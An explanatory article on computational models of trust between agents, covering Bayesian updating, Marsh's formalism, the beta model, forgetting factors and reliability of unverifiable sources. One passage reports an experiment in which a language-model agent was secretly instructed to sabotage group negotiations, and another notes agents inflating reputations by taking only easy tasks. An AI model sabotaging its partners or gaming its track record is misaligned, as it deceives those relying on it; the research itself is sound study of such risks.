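# Computational models of trust in artificial agents: telling incompetence from dishonesty

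## What it means for one agent to trust another

A computational model of trust is a method one agent uses to estimate how far it can rely on another. In this field, an agent is anything that pursues goals by its own choices, whether a person or a program. Most of the models come from research on multi-agent systems, in which many programs trade, share information or divide up work. A model represents the estimate as a number, or as a probability distribution over several possible numbers, and includes a rule for revising it with experience. An agent can fail those who rely on it by being mistaken or by lying. A single score for past performance can combine both kinds of failure, though they may call for different responses.

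Suppose a program buys electricity one day ahead for a refrigerated warehouse. The warehouse needs extra power on hot days, so each evening the program has to find out whether the next day will be hot. It can ask either of two forecasting programs, A and B, which belong to different companies. The buying program is the trustor, the agent that decides whether to rely on another, and A and B are its possible sources. A's answer, such as "tomorrow will be hot", is a report. The report may reflect a belief, which for a program means the estimate it has computed and would use to make its own choices. This use of the word does not imply an inner life. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "plan" in a similar way: an agent plans if people would associate its outputs with planning had a human produced them.

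### Expectation, reliance and trustworthiness

"Trust" can mean that the buying program expects forecaster A's report to be true, or that it acts on the report. People easily conclude from either that A deserves trust, but that depends on whether A's reports are in fact mostly true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Here the attitude is the trustor's expectation, and the property is the source's record of true reports. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) writes the relation as T(x, y) = B<sub>x</sub>(TW<sub>y</sub>(x)), meaning that x's trust in y is what x believes about y's trustworthiness towards x. The formula specifies trustworthiness towards x because a source may treat different trustors differently. For example, forecaster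 A might run its best model only for customers who pay for it.

A belief about trustworthiness can be wrong in either direction. Centeio Jorge and colleagues give the example of driving. Someone who hands the wheel to an agent that lacks the skill to drive has over-trusted it, and the result may be a crash. Someone who refuses the wheel to a good driver has under-trusted it, and has to travel some other way. A belief can also be wrong when good evidence supports it. Suppose A has been right for two hundred days, and its owner replaces the forecasting model overnight with a worse one. The next morning, the trustor's high expectation is still justified, but A no longer deserves it. In *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011) point out the same problem in online marketplaces. On a site like eBay, where old ratings counted forever,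 a seller with a very high score could begin to cheat with no immediate effect on the score.

Reliance is a decision that depends on the costs and the available alternatives as well as on the expectation. Suppose that hot and cool days are equally common, that extra power costs €100 if the program buys it in advance, and that running short on a hot day costs €200. Without a forecast, the program loses an average of €100 a day whether it always buys or never buys. Now suppose B is out of service and only 55% of A's reports are true, on hot and cool days alike. If the program buys only when A forecasts heat, its average cost falls to €95 a day. The program should therefore rely on A, even though nobody would call A trusted, because it has no other source.

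If the cost of running short rises to €2,000, as when the warehouse holds vaccines, and A improves until 90% of its reports are true, a forecast of cool weather still leaves a one in ten chance of heat. The expected loss is €200, twice the price of the extra power, so the program should buy the power every day and ignore A's forecasts until its trust in A passes 95%. A trustor can therefore sensibly rely on a source at 55% when running short costs less, and decline to rely on a much better one at 90% when it costs more. Philosophers have noticed that people, too, can rely without trusting and trust without relying. The abstract of *Public Trust* (2013) gives examples of all four combinations, including a colleague whom the writer relies on but finds untrustworthy and a best friend whom the writer both trusts and relies on. In the philosopher Richard Holton's account, quoted in the Stanford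 Encyclopedia, relying on something happening only means planning around the supposition that it will, which a person can do while doubting it.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, distinguish trust, which comes in degrees, from the decision to delegate, which is yes or no. The trustor delegates when its trust passes a threshold, which varies with its readiness to accept risk. They also add a cap on tolerable damage, which can rule out an option however small the chance of failure. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a way to delegate by degrees, called graduated authority, in which an agent with a low score may still do the work, but with limits on the value of its transactions and compulsory oversight.

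Writers disagree about what "trust" should mean. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses the word for the private threshold and calls the public record of an agent's past conduct its reputation. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir hold that trust implies a decision, so a model that only produces scores is not yet a model of trust. They have a good reason, because scores alone do not settle which agent to choose when one has a score of 0.6 based on solid evidence and another has a score of 0.8 based on very little. But this is true whatever the vocabulary, and the more common usage is more convenient. In that usage, "trust" means the expectation, "reliance" means the decision, and "trustworthiness" means how the source actually behaves.

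An experiment with language models shows how far an agent's decisions can depart from its expectations of other agents. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate twenty projects in a row. A deal needed four votes out of five, and one agent had secret instructions to prevent any agreement. Each agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and updated it after every negotiation. Only these scores carried over to the next round. Every project allowed a deal that all four honest agents could accept, and their votes were enough to pass it.

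In the setting with the clearest results, agents built on the model Grok-4.1-Fast gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 91% of their assessments. Yet they reached agreement in only 35.5 to 45% of negotiations, depending on how they computed the scores, against 45.5% for agents with no scores. They had the right expectations but did not act on them, and some rejected acceptable offers from parties they trusted, in the hope of better terms. When Sarker and colleagues added instructions on how to use the scores in proposing and voting, agreement rose to between 61.5 and 66%. The instructions alone do not explain the gain, since agents that received them with every score fixed at 0.5 agreed only 49% of the time. It is unclear how far these results generalize. With two tougher bargainers, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and agents built on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which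 formed the most accurate scores, showed no clear gain from the added instructions.

Many philosophers would say that accounts that treat trust as a judgement of risk leave out what makes it special. People may feel betrayed when a friend fails them, but only disappointed when an alarm clock does. Annette Baier, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, attributes this difference to goodwill. In her view, trusting people means counting on them to act out of care, and not merely predicting that they will act. Nearly all computational models leave goodwill out and treat trust as a judgement of risk. This matters little to the buying program, since a true forecast is equally useful to it whatever the source's motive for sending it. The motive still matters to such a program as evidence of what the source will do once its circumstances change.

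### Why artificial agents need estimates of trust

If one company owned the buying program and both forecasters, it could test them, read their code and replace whichever did worse. Trust models are for cases where nobody can do this. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes open systems, in which agents come and go under no central control. The agents serve different owners, so it is sensible to assume that each acts in its own interest. An agent can sell poor goods, leave as soon as it has the money and come back under a new name. No agent has enough computing power or bandwidth to learn everything about the others before it must act.

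Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or will return a favour, when it could gain by doing otherwise. Castelfranchi and Falcone think definitions that require a temptation to defect are too narrow, because partners in a joint plan may want exactly the same outcome and still depend on each other's work. The forecasting example supports their view, since the buying program has to judge how good A's forecasts are even if A has nothing to gain from a bad one.

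Pinyol and Sabater-Mir explain the limits of other ways to protect a trustor. Cryptography can show that a message came from A and was not altered on the way, but not that the forecast is any good. A central authority can forbid certain actions and punish those who take them, but it is badly placed to judge the quality of an exchange, because quality depends on what each party wanted from it. That leaves agents to keep their own estimates of one another and avoid those that did badly.

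Good rules can reduce an agent's need to judge its partners. Ramchurn and colleagues distinguish system-level trust, where the rules of an interaction push participants towards good conduct, from individual-level trust, where an agent relies on its own beliefs about a partner. In an auction with open bidding, the auctioneer cannot tamper with bids because everyone hears them. This protects the bidders, but it does not make them reveal what the goods are worth to them. Such protocols also tend to be less efficient, and where designers will not accept that loss, agents have to rely on their own estimates of their partners.

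In 2004 these problems arose mostly in research prototypes and online markets, but they now arise for agents built on large language models. Reid and colleagues sort such deployments by who governs them. A single organisation can trust its own agents because it knows where they came from. Several organisations under shared rules can rely on a common framework for assurance about participants. On the open internet no one provides that assurance, and agents distrust strangers by default. Reid and colleagues interviewed companies in mid-2026 and report that few organisations were yet deliberately connecting different agents across their business. However, consumers' own agents had begun using companies' customer services without any prior agreement about conduct.

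The technical standards through which such agents meet do little to help them choose partners. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reviews the main ones. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents find and message each other, but neither addresses whether an unfamiliar agent will do its job. Under Google's protocol, each agent publishes a card listing its skills, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that these are the agent's own claims. One remedy is a public registry, kept on a blockchain, that stores agents' identities and feedback on their work. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives three reasons to doubt that this is enough: established agents have an advantage over new ones, some harms, such as leaks of private data, are hard to trace to the agent responsible, and many practical fixes bring back the trusted authority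 that the registry was meant to replace. Many agents could not use a track record anyway. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), most systems treated every interaction as if it were the first and kept no memory of how a partner had behaved.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

An agent that does keep a record needs a way to turn it into an expectation. The usual tool is probability, meaning the trustor's degree of belief that a single event will happen, such as A's report tonight being true, rather than a long-run frequency. A degree of belief of 0.7 means that the trustor would consider €70 a fair price for a ticket that pays €100 if the report turns out to be true. Economists arrived at the same notion of trust separately. Dominic Furlong describes a purely calculative theory in which agents form subjective probabilities about what others will do, which assumes that they can assign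 such a probability to any future event. He argues that another conception of trust fits better if some of the calculations are too hard for an agent even when it has the information.

Bayes' rule states how a degree of belief should change with evidence. It takes its simplest form in odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. Let H<sub>1</sub> and H<sub>2</sub> be two rival hypotheses and E a new piece of evidence. Then

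$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds after the evidence. The right side is the odds before the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H<sub>1</sub> is true divided by its probability if H<sub>2</sub> is true.

Suppose a forecaster is either good, with 90% of its reports true, or poor, with 60% true, and the buying program starts with even odds that A is good. A's first forecast is right. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the odds that A is good become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. A second correct forecast raises the odds to 2.25 to 1. A's third forecast is wrong. A good forecaster errs 10% of the time and a poor one 40%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.4, and the odds fall to 0.5625 to 1, a probability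 of 36%. The probability that A's next report will be true is now 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.6, or about 71%, slightly below the 75% for an untested forecaster. With these figures, it takes four correct forecasts to outweigh one error.

The multiplication assumes that, for either kind of forecaster, success on one day has no bearing on success the next. It also allows only two kinds of forecaster, and a source that is right 30% of the time fits neither.

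When evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of that evidence changes the odds. In a desert summer, for example, good and poor forecasters alike will correctly predict heat, so a month of correct forecasts is almost no evidence of which kind A is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. This works if the trustor merely counts successes, but a trustor that applies Bayes' rule and accounts for how easy the tasks were gives those successes hardly any weight.

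Castelfranchi and Falcone object to reducing trust to a probability. They argue that a worried father who wants to know whether a young man will see his daughter home safely asks about the man's character and upbringing, not for a number. Two equal probabilities can also call for different action. The buying program may expect a usable forecast only half the time because the network link to A keeps failing, or because A itself does. A better link would fix only the first problem. This is an argument against using a single probability without explaining its source. It is a weaker argument against using probabilities in general, since Castelfranchi and Falcone's own measure of trust multiplies several degrees of belief, including the beliefs that circumstances will allow the task and that the other agent is able to do it. A trustor can keep those probabilities separate and revise each using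 the evidence relevant to it.

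## Trust as an expectation revised by experience

The buying program could apply Bayes' rule because it already had figures for how often good and poor forecasters are right. A trustor that meets an unfamiliar source seldom has such figures. It has to build its expectation from how the source behaves, and models of trust differ mainly in how they turn a history of experiences into a number.

### Marsh's formalism

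*Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) was one of the first attempts to represent an artificial agent's trust as a number. It distinguishes three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's readiness to trust others in general, based on all its past experience. General trust is its trust in one other agent, regardless of the situation. Situational trust is its trust in that agent for a particular task. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane.

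All three run from −1, which stands for complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh leaves out +1 because he thinks that trusting someone involves considering them, and an agent that trusts blindly has stopped doing so. His formula for situational trust is

$$T_x(y,\alpha) = U_x(\alpha) \times I_x(\alpha) \times \widehat{T}_x(y)$$

Here x is the trustor, y is the source and α is the situation. U is the situation's utility, or what x stands to gain or lose, on a scale from −1 to +1. I is the situation's importance to x, from 0 to 1. The last term is x's estimate of its general trust in y. Suppose the buying program's general trust in forecaster A is 0.6, and that getting a forecast has a utility of 0.8 and an importance of 0.9. The program's situational trust in A is then about 0.43.

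The program relies on A if this figure exceeds what Marsh calls the cooperation threshold:

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{perceived competence} + \widehat{T}_x(y)} \times I_x(\alpha)$$

With a perceived risk of 0.4 and a perceived competence of 0.7, the threshold is about 0.28, so the program relies on A. The threshold rises with perceived risk and falls with perceived competence.

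The trustor estimates a source's competence from memory where possible. If it has used the source for similar tasks, it averages how competent the source proved in those tasks. If it knows the source only from other tasks, it multiplies the average from those by its general trust. For a stranger, Marsh multiplies the trustor's basic trust by the importance of the task. That figure contains no information about the stranger, so whether an agent thinks newcomers are fairly competent depends on how trusting it is.

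Marsh lists many of the formula's faults himself. A negative utility multiplied by negative trust gives positive situational trust. The threshold is infinite if perceived competence and general trust add up to zero, and negative if they add up to less. For example, if a source has a competence of 0.25 and a general trust of −0.75, and risk, utility and importance are all 1, the threshold is −2 and situational trust is −0.75. Situational trust exceeds the threshold, so under the rule the trustor relies on a source that it strongly distrusts. Marsh calls such thresholds nonsensical and suggests that later versions might take trust out of the formula again.

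Importance also has no effect on the decision when the source has a record, because it multiplies both situational trust and the threshold. If the importance of the forecast falls from 0.9 to 0.3, both numbers fall to a third of what they were and the decision stays the same. Marsh wanted important tasks to require more trust. However, Marsh's second version of the threshold, for urgent jobs, divides by importance instead of multiplying by it, so greater importance makes reliance easier.

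A more basic difficulty is that Marsh's trust values are hard to interpret. Marsh describes them as subjective probabilities of trustworthy behaviour, but they can be negative, and a probability cannot. Situational trust also combines the expectation about the source's behaviour with utility and importance, which belong to the decision to rely on the source. It therefore changes when the trustor's stakes change, even if the source behaves exactly as before.

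### Optimists, pessimists and realists

The formula requires an estimate of general trust, which Marsh's agents derive from the trust values they recorded in similar situations with the same source. An optimist takes the highest value, a pessimist the lowest, and a realist the mean.

Because memory is limited, the optimist's and pessimist's estimates can jump when an old experience is forgotten. Suppose an agent can remember three values, which are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 from oldest to newest. The optimist's estimate is 0.8, the pessimist's 0.2 and the realist's 0.5. Another experience worth 0.5 then pushes the oldest value out of memory. The optimist's estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.5, although the source has done nothing wrong, while the realist's falls only to 0.4. Marsh recognises the problem but answers that trust normally changes gradually, so such peaks should be rare. The highest and lowest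 values also fail to reflect how much evidence there is, so one excellent experience among a hundred bad ones is enough to give an optimist a high estimate.

A trust value of 0 is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the agent knows nothing about a source or that a source it once trusted has since behaved badly. Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt (2002), in *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation*, criticise Marsh's scale as arbitrary and point to problems at its extremes and at zero. Their alternative starts from the encounters between agents.

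### From a history to a number

Mui and colleagues define trust as a "subjective expectation" that one agent has about another's future behaviour, based on the history of their encounters. They prefer "expectation" to "probability" to stress that trust summarises many encounters. In each encounter the other agent either cooperates or defects, with some unknown tendency to cooperate. Trust is the average value of that tendency given everything the trustor has seen.

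Jonker and Treur (1999), in *Formal Analysis of Models for the Dynamics of Trust Based on Experiences*, study functions that take a sequence of experiences and return a trust value, and describe properties that such a function may have. One is future independence, which requires that trust at any moment depend only on experiences up to that moment. Another is monotonicity, which requires that a history at least as good as another at every step lead to at least as much trust. A third, which they call indistinguishable past, holds when the order of past experiences makes no difference.

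Future independence is hard to dispute, since no trustor can use experiences it has not yet had. Indistinguishable past, the property that the order of experiences does not matter, is more open to question. A function with this property gives the same score to a forecaster that was right eight times and then wrong twice as to one that was wrong twice and then right eight times, although the first may have got worse and the second may have improved.

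Only experiments can show whether people's trust follows such rules. Jonker, Schalken and colleagues (2004) observe in *Human Experiments in Trust Dynamics* that trust models usually rest on intuition and common sense. They examined how trust changed over time in 238 people who had positive and negative experiences, and compared the results with properties that earlier work had only proposed. A model that describes people well can still be a poor guide for a program, because people may give too much weight to a single bad experience. Most later work on artificial agents starts instead from a model that derives the trustor's expectation from Bayes' rule.

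### The beta model

Let θ (theta) be the unknown probability that a source's next report will be true. The trustor counts each true report as a success and each false one as a failure. Suppose that, before any experience, the trustor considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally credible. This is a uniform prior, and Mui and colleagues use it for agents that are complete strangers.

If reports are independent of one another once θ is fixed, the probability of a particular sequence with s successes and f failures is θ<sup>s</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>f</sup>. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule makes the trustor's new degree of belief in each value of θ proportional to this expression. Scaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives

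$$p(\theta \mid s,f) = \frac{(s+f+1)!}{s!\,f!}\;\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{f}$$

This curve is a beta distribution, with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. The probability that the next report will be true is the average of θ under the curve:

$$E[\theta] = \int_0^1 \theta\, p(\theta \mid s,f)\, d\theta = \frac{(s+f+1)!}{s!\,f!} \times \frac{(s+1)!\,f!}{(s+f+2)!} = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The result is the source's success rate, calculated as if the trustor had seen one extra success and one extra failure. With no experience, the expectation is 0.5. After one success it is 0.67, whereas the raw success rate would be 1. Eight successes and two failures give 9/12, or 0.75.

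*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) bases a rating system for online markets on this formula. It allows s and f to be fractions, so a half-satisfied customer can record half a success and half a failure. For outcomes of several kinds, such as a forecast that is exact, slightly off or badly wrong, a similar model uses a related curve, the Dirichlet distribution, with a separate count for each kind. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) shows that both models are special cases of one procedure, in which the trustor chooses a prior and a likelihood and updates with each new observation.

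### How much evidence lies behind an expectation

Eighty successes and twenty failures give an expectation of 81/102, or 0.79, not much above the 0.75 that eight and two give. But the curve is much narrower after a hundred experiences than after ten. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the plausible values of θ spread around the average, falls from 0.12 to 0.04. If each source now makes one more error, the expectation falls to 0.69 for the source with ten experiences and stays at 0.79, after rounding, for the source with a hundred.

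For a single decision with fixed costs, the width makes no difference. The buying program should treat a 75% chance of a true report the same whether it rests on ten reports or a thousand. Width matters when the program can choose to learn more. It might try a little-known source on a few days when a mistake would cost little, because the results could change its later choices, but it would learn almost nothing from testing a source it has used a thousand times.

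Mui and colleagues calculate how many encounters a trustor needs for a given level of confidence. If m is the number of encounters, ε (epsilon) the largest error the trustor will accept in the observed success rate, and δ (delta) the accepted chance of a larger error, then it is enough that

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The trustor needs 738 encounters to be 95% sure that its estimate is within 0.05 of the true rate, and 185 to be as sure that it is within 0.1. The formula covers every possible value of θ, so it gives a higher number than necessary when a source is almost always right. It also assumes that encounters are independent, which Mui and colleagues admit is unrealistic when the same two agents keep meeting.

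Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, represents the amount of evidence directly. It replaces the single probability with an opinion, made up of three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Jøsang and Ismail connect opinions to the beta model as follows:

$$b = \frac{s}{s+f+2}, \qquad d = \frac{f}{s+f+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{s+f+2}$$

Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives back the expectation. The table works this out for several records.

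| Successes | Failures | Expectation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The first and fourth records have the same expectation, but one belongs to a stranger and the other to a source that is wrong half the time. Marsh's scale could give both a 0, while an opinion distinguishes them.

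Uncertainty in this sense depends only on the number of experiences, not on whether they agree. Ten successes leave the same uncertainty, 0.17, as five successes and five failures, but the beta curve is much narrower after the ten successes, with a standard deviation of 0.08 rather than 0.14. A trustor should therefore use the width of the curve to judge how precisely it has estimated θ.

### Sources with no record

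A model that learns from experience is of little use when an agent has no experience of its partner, which is normal in large markets. Liu cites a study by Resnick and Zeckhauser of five months of trading on eBay, in which 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once and 98.9% traded fewer than four times. Hardly any buyer could reach 185 encounters with one seller, let alone 738.

With so few experiences, the expectation depends mostly on the prior. A uniform prior gives every newcomer an expectation of 0.5, which is itself an assumption. Suppose the buying program knows that forecasters of this type are right about three times in four. It can begin with a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 1, which has an average of 0.75. If it is wary of newcomers, it can use parameters of 1 and 3 and start at 0.25. After 8 successes and 2 failures, the first prior leads to an expectation of 0.79 and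 the second to 0.64. After 80 successes and 20 failures, the figures are 0.80 and 0.78, so the choice of prior hardly matters. Liu lists this choice among the field's open questions.

Jøsang and Ismail note that an agent can erase its record by changing its name, which lets sources exploit a generous prior. With a uniform prior, a forecaster that was right twice and wrong eight times has an expectation of 0.25, and it can double this to 0.5 by registering under a new name. The wary prior removes nearly all of the advantage, since the old name would score 0.21 and the new one 0.25. But it also places every honest newcomer at 0.25, and if trustors then refuse to deal with them, these newcomers can never show that they are better.

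A trustor with too little experience of its own can use reports from third parties, if it has some way to judge those reports. Liu concludes that credentials and fixed policies may be the only way to establish trust when the trustor has no such contacts and no knowledge of the field.

### Forgetting

The beta model only counts correct and incorrect reports, so it gives old reports the same weight as recent ones. That makes sense if θ never changes. But forecaster A's owner may replace its forecasting model overnight. If the new model is worse, two hundred correct reports from the old one would keep the estimate of A's reliability too high for months.

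Jøsang and Ismail discount old experiences with a forgetting factor, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. After each new experience, the trustor multiplies its old counts of successes and failures by λ and then adds the new result. At λ = 1 all experiences count equally, and at λ = 0 only the latest counts. The trustor needs to store only the two running totals.

With λ = 0.9, the latest of ten experiences has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on, for a total of about 6.51. If a source has eight successes followed by two failures, the failures weigh 1.9 and the successes 4.61, so the expectation is 5.61/8.51, or 0.66. If the two failures came first, they weigh only 0.82 and the expectation is 0.79. Without forgetting, the expectation would be 0.75 in both cases.

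A smaller factor makes the trustor react faster. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, follow a source that succeeds five times and then fails once. Without forgetting, the failure lowers the expectation from 0.86 to 0.75. With a factor of 0.5, the failure lowers it from 0.75 to just under 0.5, almost cancelling the five successes. Such a large drop is sensible if the source's behaviour has really changed, but an overreaction if the source just fails occasionally.

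ElSalamouny and colleagues prove that forgetting also limits how certain a trustor can become. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on never add up to more than 10, so a trustor with this factor is never more certain than one that has seen ten experiences and forgotten none of them, however long the record. Even after a thousand successes and no errors, its expectation stays below 11/12, or about 0.92. The vaccine warehouse requires 95%, so with λ = 0.9 the buying program would never use A's forecasts. Without forgetting, 19 correct reports in a row would be enough.

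The right factor depends on how quickly sources change, which the trustor usually does not know. ElSalamouny and colleagues mention a proposal to set it at 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of experiences over which behaviour stays the same, but point out that nobody had explained how to estimate m. Counting by experiences also treats ten forecasts from one source over ten hours the same as ten from another over ten years, although the older record is more likely to be out of date. Marsh's agents can limit their memory by time instead, which would treat the two records differently.

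ElSalamouny and colleagues compare forgetting with a hidden Markov model, which represents change explicitly. The model assumes that the source is always in one of several states, each with its own success rate, and that the trustor cannot see which. In their example, one state produces mostly successes and has a 1% chance of ending at each step. The other ends sooner and produces failures 95% of the time. A trustor that knows these figures can work out from recent results which state the source is probably in. It can become very sure of a source during a stable period and still react quickly when several failures come together. However, it must estimate each state's success rate and the chances of switching between states, which takes far more data than keeping two running totals. ElSalamouny and colleagues find that the accuracy of simple forgetting depends heavily on how stable the source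 is.

### Outcomes the trustor does not see

All these models assume that the trustor learns how each experience turned out. The buying program can read a thermometer the next day whether or not it followed the forecast, but a customer choosing a repair firm learns only about the firms it hires. If a good firm happens to do badly on its first job and the customer never hires it again, its score will stay low because no new experience can correct it. Too little trust may therefore persist, while too much tends to correct itself, since relying on a bad source produces failures that the trustor can count.

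Missing results also distort the counts when failures are more likely to go missing than successes. Jøsang and Ismail report that people often do not bother to give feedback and that negative feedback is especially hard to obtain. Suppose a seller completes eighty good sales and twenty bad ones. If half of the satisfied customers leave a rating but only a fifth of the dissatisfied ones do, the record contains forty successes and four failures. The beta model then gives an expected success rate of 0.89, well above the true rate of 0.80, and its distribution is narrower than it should be. More ratings from the same customers would narrow it further around the wrong value. To correct the error, the trustor would need to know how often satisfied and dissatisfied customers leave no rating.

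Sometimes the trustor cannot tell whether an exchange it took part in went well. Liu suggests counting ignorance as a third kind of outcome, along with belief and disbelief. This is reasonable, but it measures something different from the uncertainty in Jøsang and Ismail's model. That uncertainty shrinks with every experience, whereas the count of ignorance can keep growing for as long as the trustor uses a source whose work is hard to check. If the truth never comes out, the trustor has nothing to count and must judge reports by other means, such as comparing sources with one another.

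### Honest in small things

Some sources behave well to be trusted later. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, gained partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset its owner can cash in with a single large fraud.

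In the basic beta model, a seller with fifty honest €10 sales has an expectation of 51/52, or 0.98, whether the next item is a postcard or a painting. Jøsang and Ismail allow feedback on valuable transactions to count for more. If a €1,000 sale counts as one experience and smaller sales count in proportion, the fifty small sales add up to only half an experience. The expectation is then 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, which is close to the 0.5 for a stranger. This makes a good reputation harder to build, but a seller who expects to make €100,000 from a fraud may be willing to make a number of honest €1,000 sales first.

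The weakness comes from assuming that θ is the same whatever is at stake. That is often reasonable for mistakes, since a forecaster with a poor model will be wrong about as often whether or not it gains from the error. It is unreasonable for a source that decides each time whether to be honest according to what it would gain. Bayes' rule can handle such a source if the trustor includes it among the hypotheses. Suppose an honest seller delivers 98% of small orders and a seller who plans a large fraud takes care to deliver all of them. Each successful small sale then makes fraud slightly more probable, and fifty in a row multiply its odds by about 2.7. A trustor that reasons this way breaks the rule of monotonicity with good reason, since a perfect record can be more suspicious than one with an occasional failed delivery.

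Forgetting prevents a long good record from protecting a seller who has begun to cheat, but it also lets the seller recover its reputation after cheating. With λ = 0.9, a fraud keeps only 12% of its original weight after twenty honest sales. Hazard and Singh (2009) therefore propose comparing reputation systems by how they respond to a strategic agent that tries to maximise its own gain, and they apply this test to several well-known models.

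Marsh's situational trust suggests a more cautious approach, in which the buyer counts only experiences from similar situations. Fifty postcard deliveries then give the buyer no evidence of how the seller behaves when it could keep €100,000. The buyer therefore treats the seller as a newcomer when buying the painting, and can insist on an expert's opinion or withhold payment until one arrives.

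## Judging a source when the truth is not known

A buyer who waits for an expert's opinion on the painting then has to judge the expert. Counting how often the expert has been right is little help, because it may never become clear whether the painting is genuine, and the buyer may hear from this expert only once. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two ways of forming trust. In outcome-based trust, the trustor compares reports with what later turned out to be true, as the makers of a pregnancy test can. In belief-based trust, the trustor has no outcomes to check, so it compares reports with what it already believes.

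The second method revises belief in the claim and trust in its source together. Someone who hears that the Earth is flat should consider a flat Earth very slightly more probable and the speaker less reliable. The size of each change depends on how the trustor thinks an unreliable source behaves.

### Reliable sources and randomisers

In a model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or a randomiser, whose answers have no connection with the truth. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) points out that real sources do not answer at random. The randomiser represents the trustor's ignorance of how an unreliable source arrives at its answers.

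Let h be the trustor's prior probability that the claim is true, r its probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that a randomiser says yes. Write H for the claim and R for the source being reliable. After one positive report, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{h\,[r+(1-r)a]}{h\,[r+(1-r)a]+(1-h)(1-r)a}$$

$$P(R \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}$$

Suppose the buyer gives the painting a 10% chance of being genuine and each expert a 60% chance of being reliable, and expects a randomiser to say yes half the time. Three experts who have not consulted one another then say the painting is genuine.

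| Positive reports | Belief that the painting is genuine | Trust in the first expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Belief that the painting is genuine rises with every report, because a positive report is four times as probable for a genuine painting (0.8) as for a fake (0.2). Trust in the first expert falls sharply and then recovers, although that expert says nothing more. If the painting is a fake, an expert who called it genuine must be a randomiser. If it is genuine, the expert is reliable with probability 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Trust in the expert is therefore always 0.75 times the belief that the painting is genuine. It can never exceed 0.75, however many colleagues agree, because a randomiser would also call a genuine painting genuine half the time.

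A surprising report can raise trust. In this model, a positive report does so whenever the claim is more probable than a randomiser saying yes. Suppose the expert instead names the painter, and the buyer had given that painter a 10% chance. A randomiser picking from a list of twenty names would choose this one only 5% of the time, so trust rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

In the model, trust in a source falls to zero if the source contradicts itself. If one expert calls the painting genuine, then a fake, then genuine again, at least one report is false, so the expert cannot be reliable and belief returns to 10%. The same happens even when a careful expert changes a verdict after an X-ray.

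The figures in the table also hold only if the experts are independent. Suppose they trained at the same school, so that either all are reliable or all are randomisers, each guessing separately. Three positive reports then raise belief to only 0.59. If the second and third experts just repeat the first expert's report, belief stays at 0.31.

### Sources that are systematically wrong

A source can be worse than a randomiser, in which case it is known in the literature as anti-reliable. Merdes and colleagues give the example of an instrument with the ends of its scale swapped, so that it shows "hot" when it is cold. Once the trustor knows about the swap, the instrument is as useful as a correct one, because the trustor can believe the opposite of each reading.

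The philosopher Erik Olsson's model, from 2011, allows for them. The trustor keeps a distribution τ(x) over the source's reliability x, from 1 (always right) through 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 0 (always wrong). It is often a beta distribution, the curve that also describes a record of successes and failures. If p is the trustor's belief in the claim and M the average of the distribution, a positive report changes them to

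$$p' = \frac{Mp}{Mp+(1-M)(1-p)}$$

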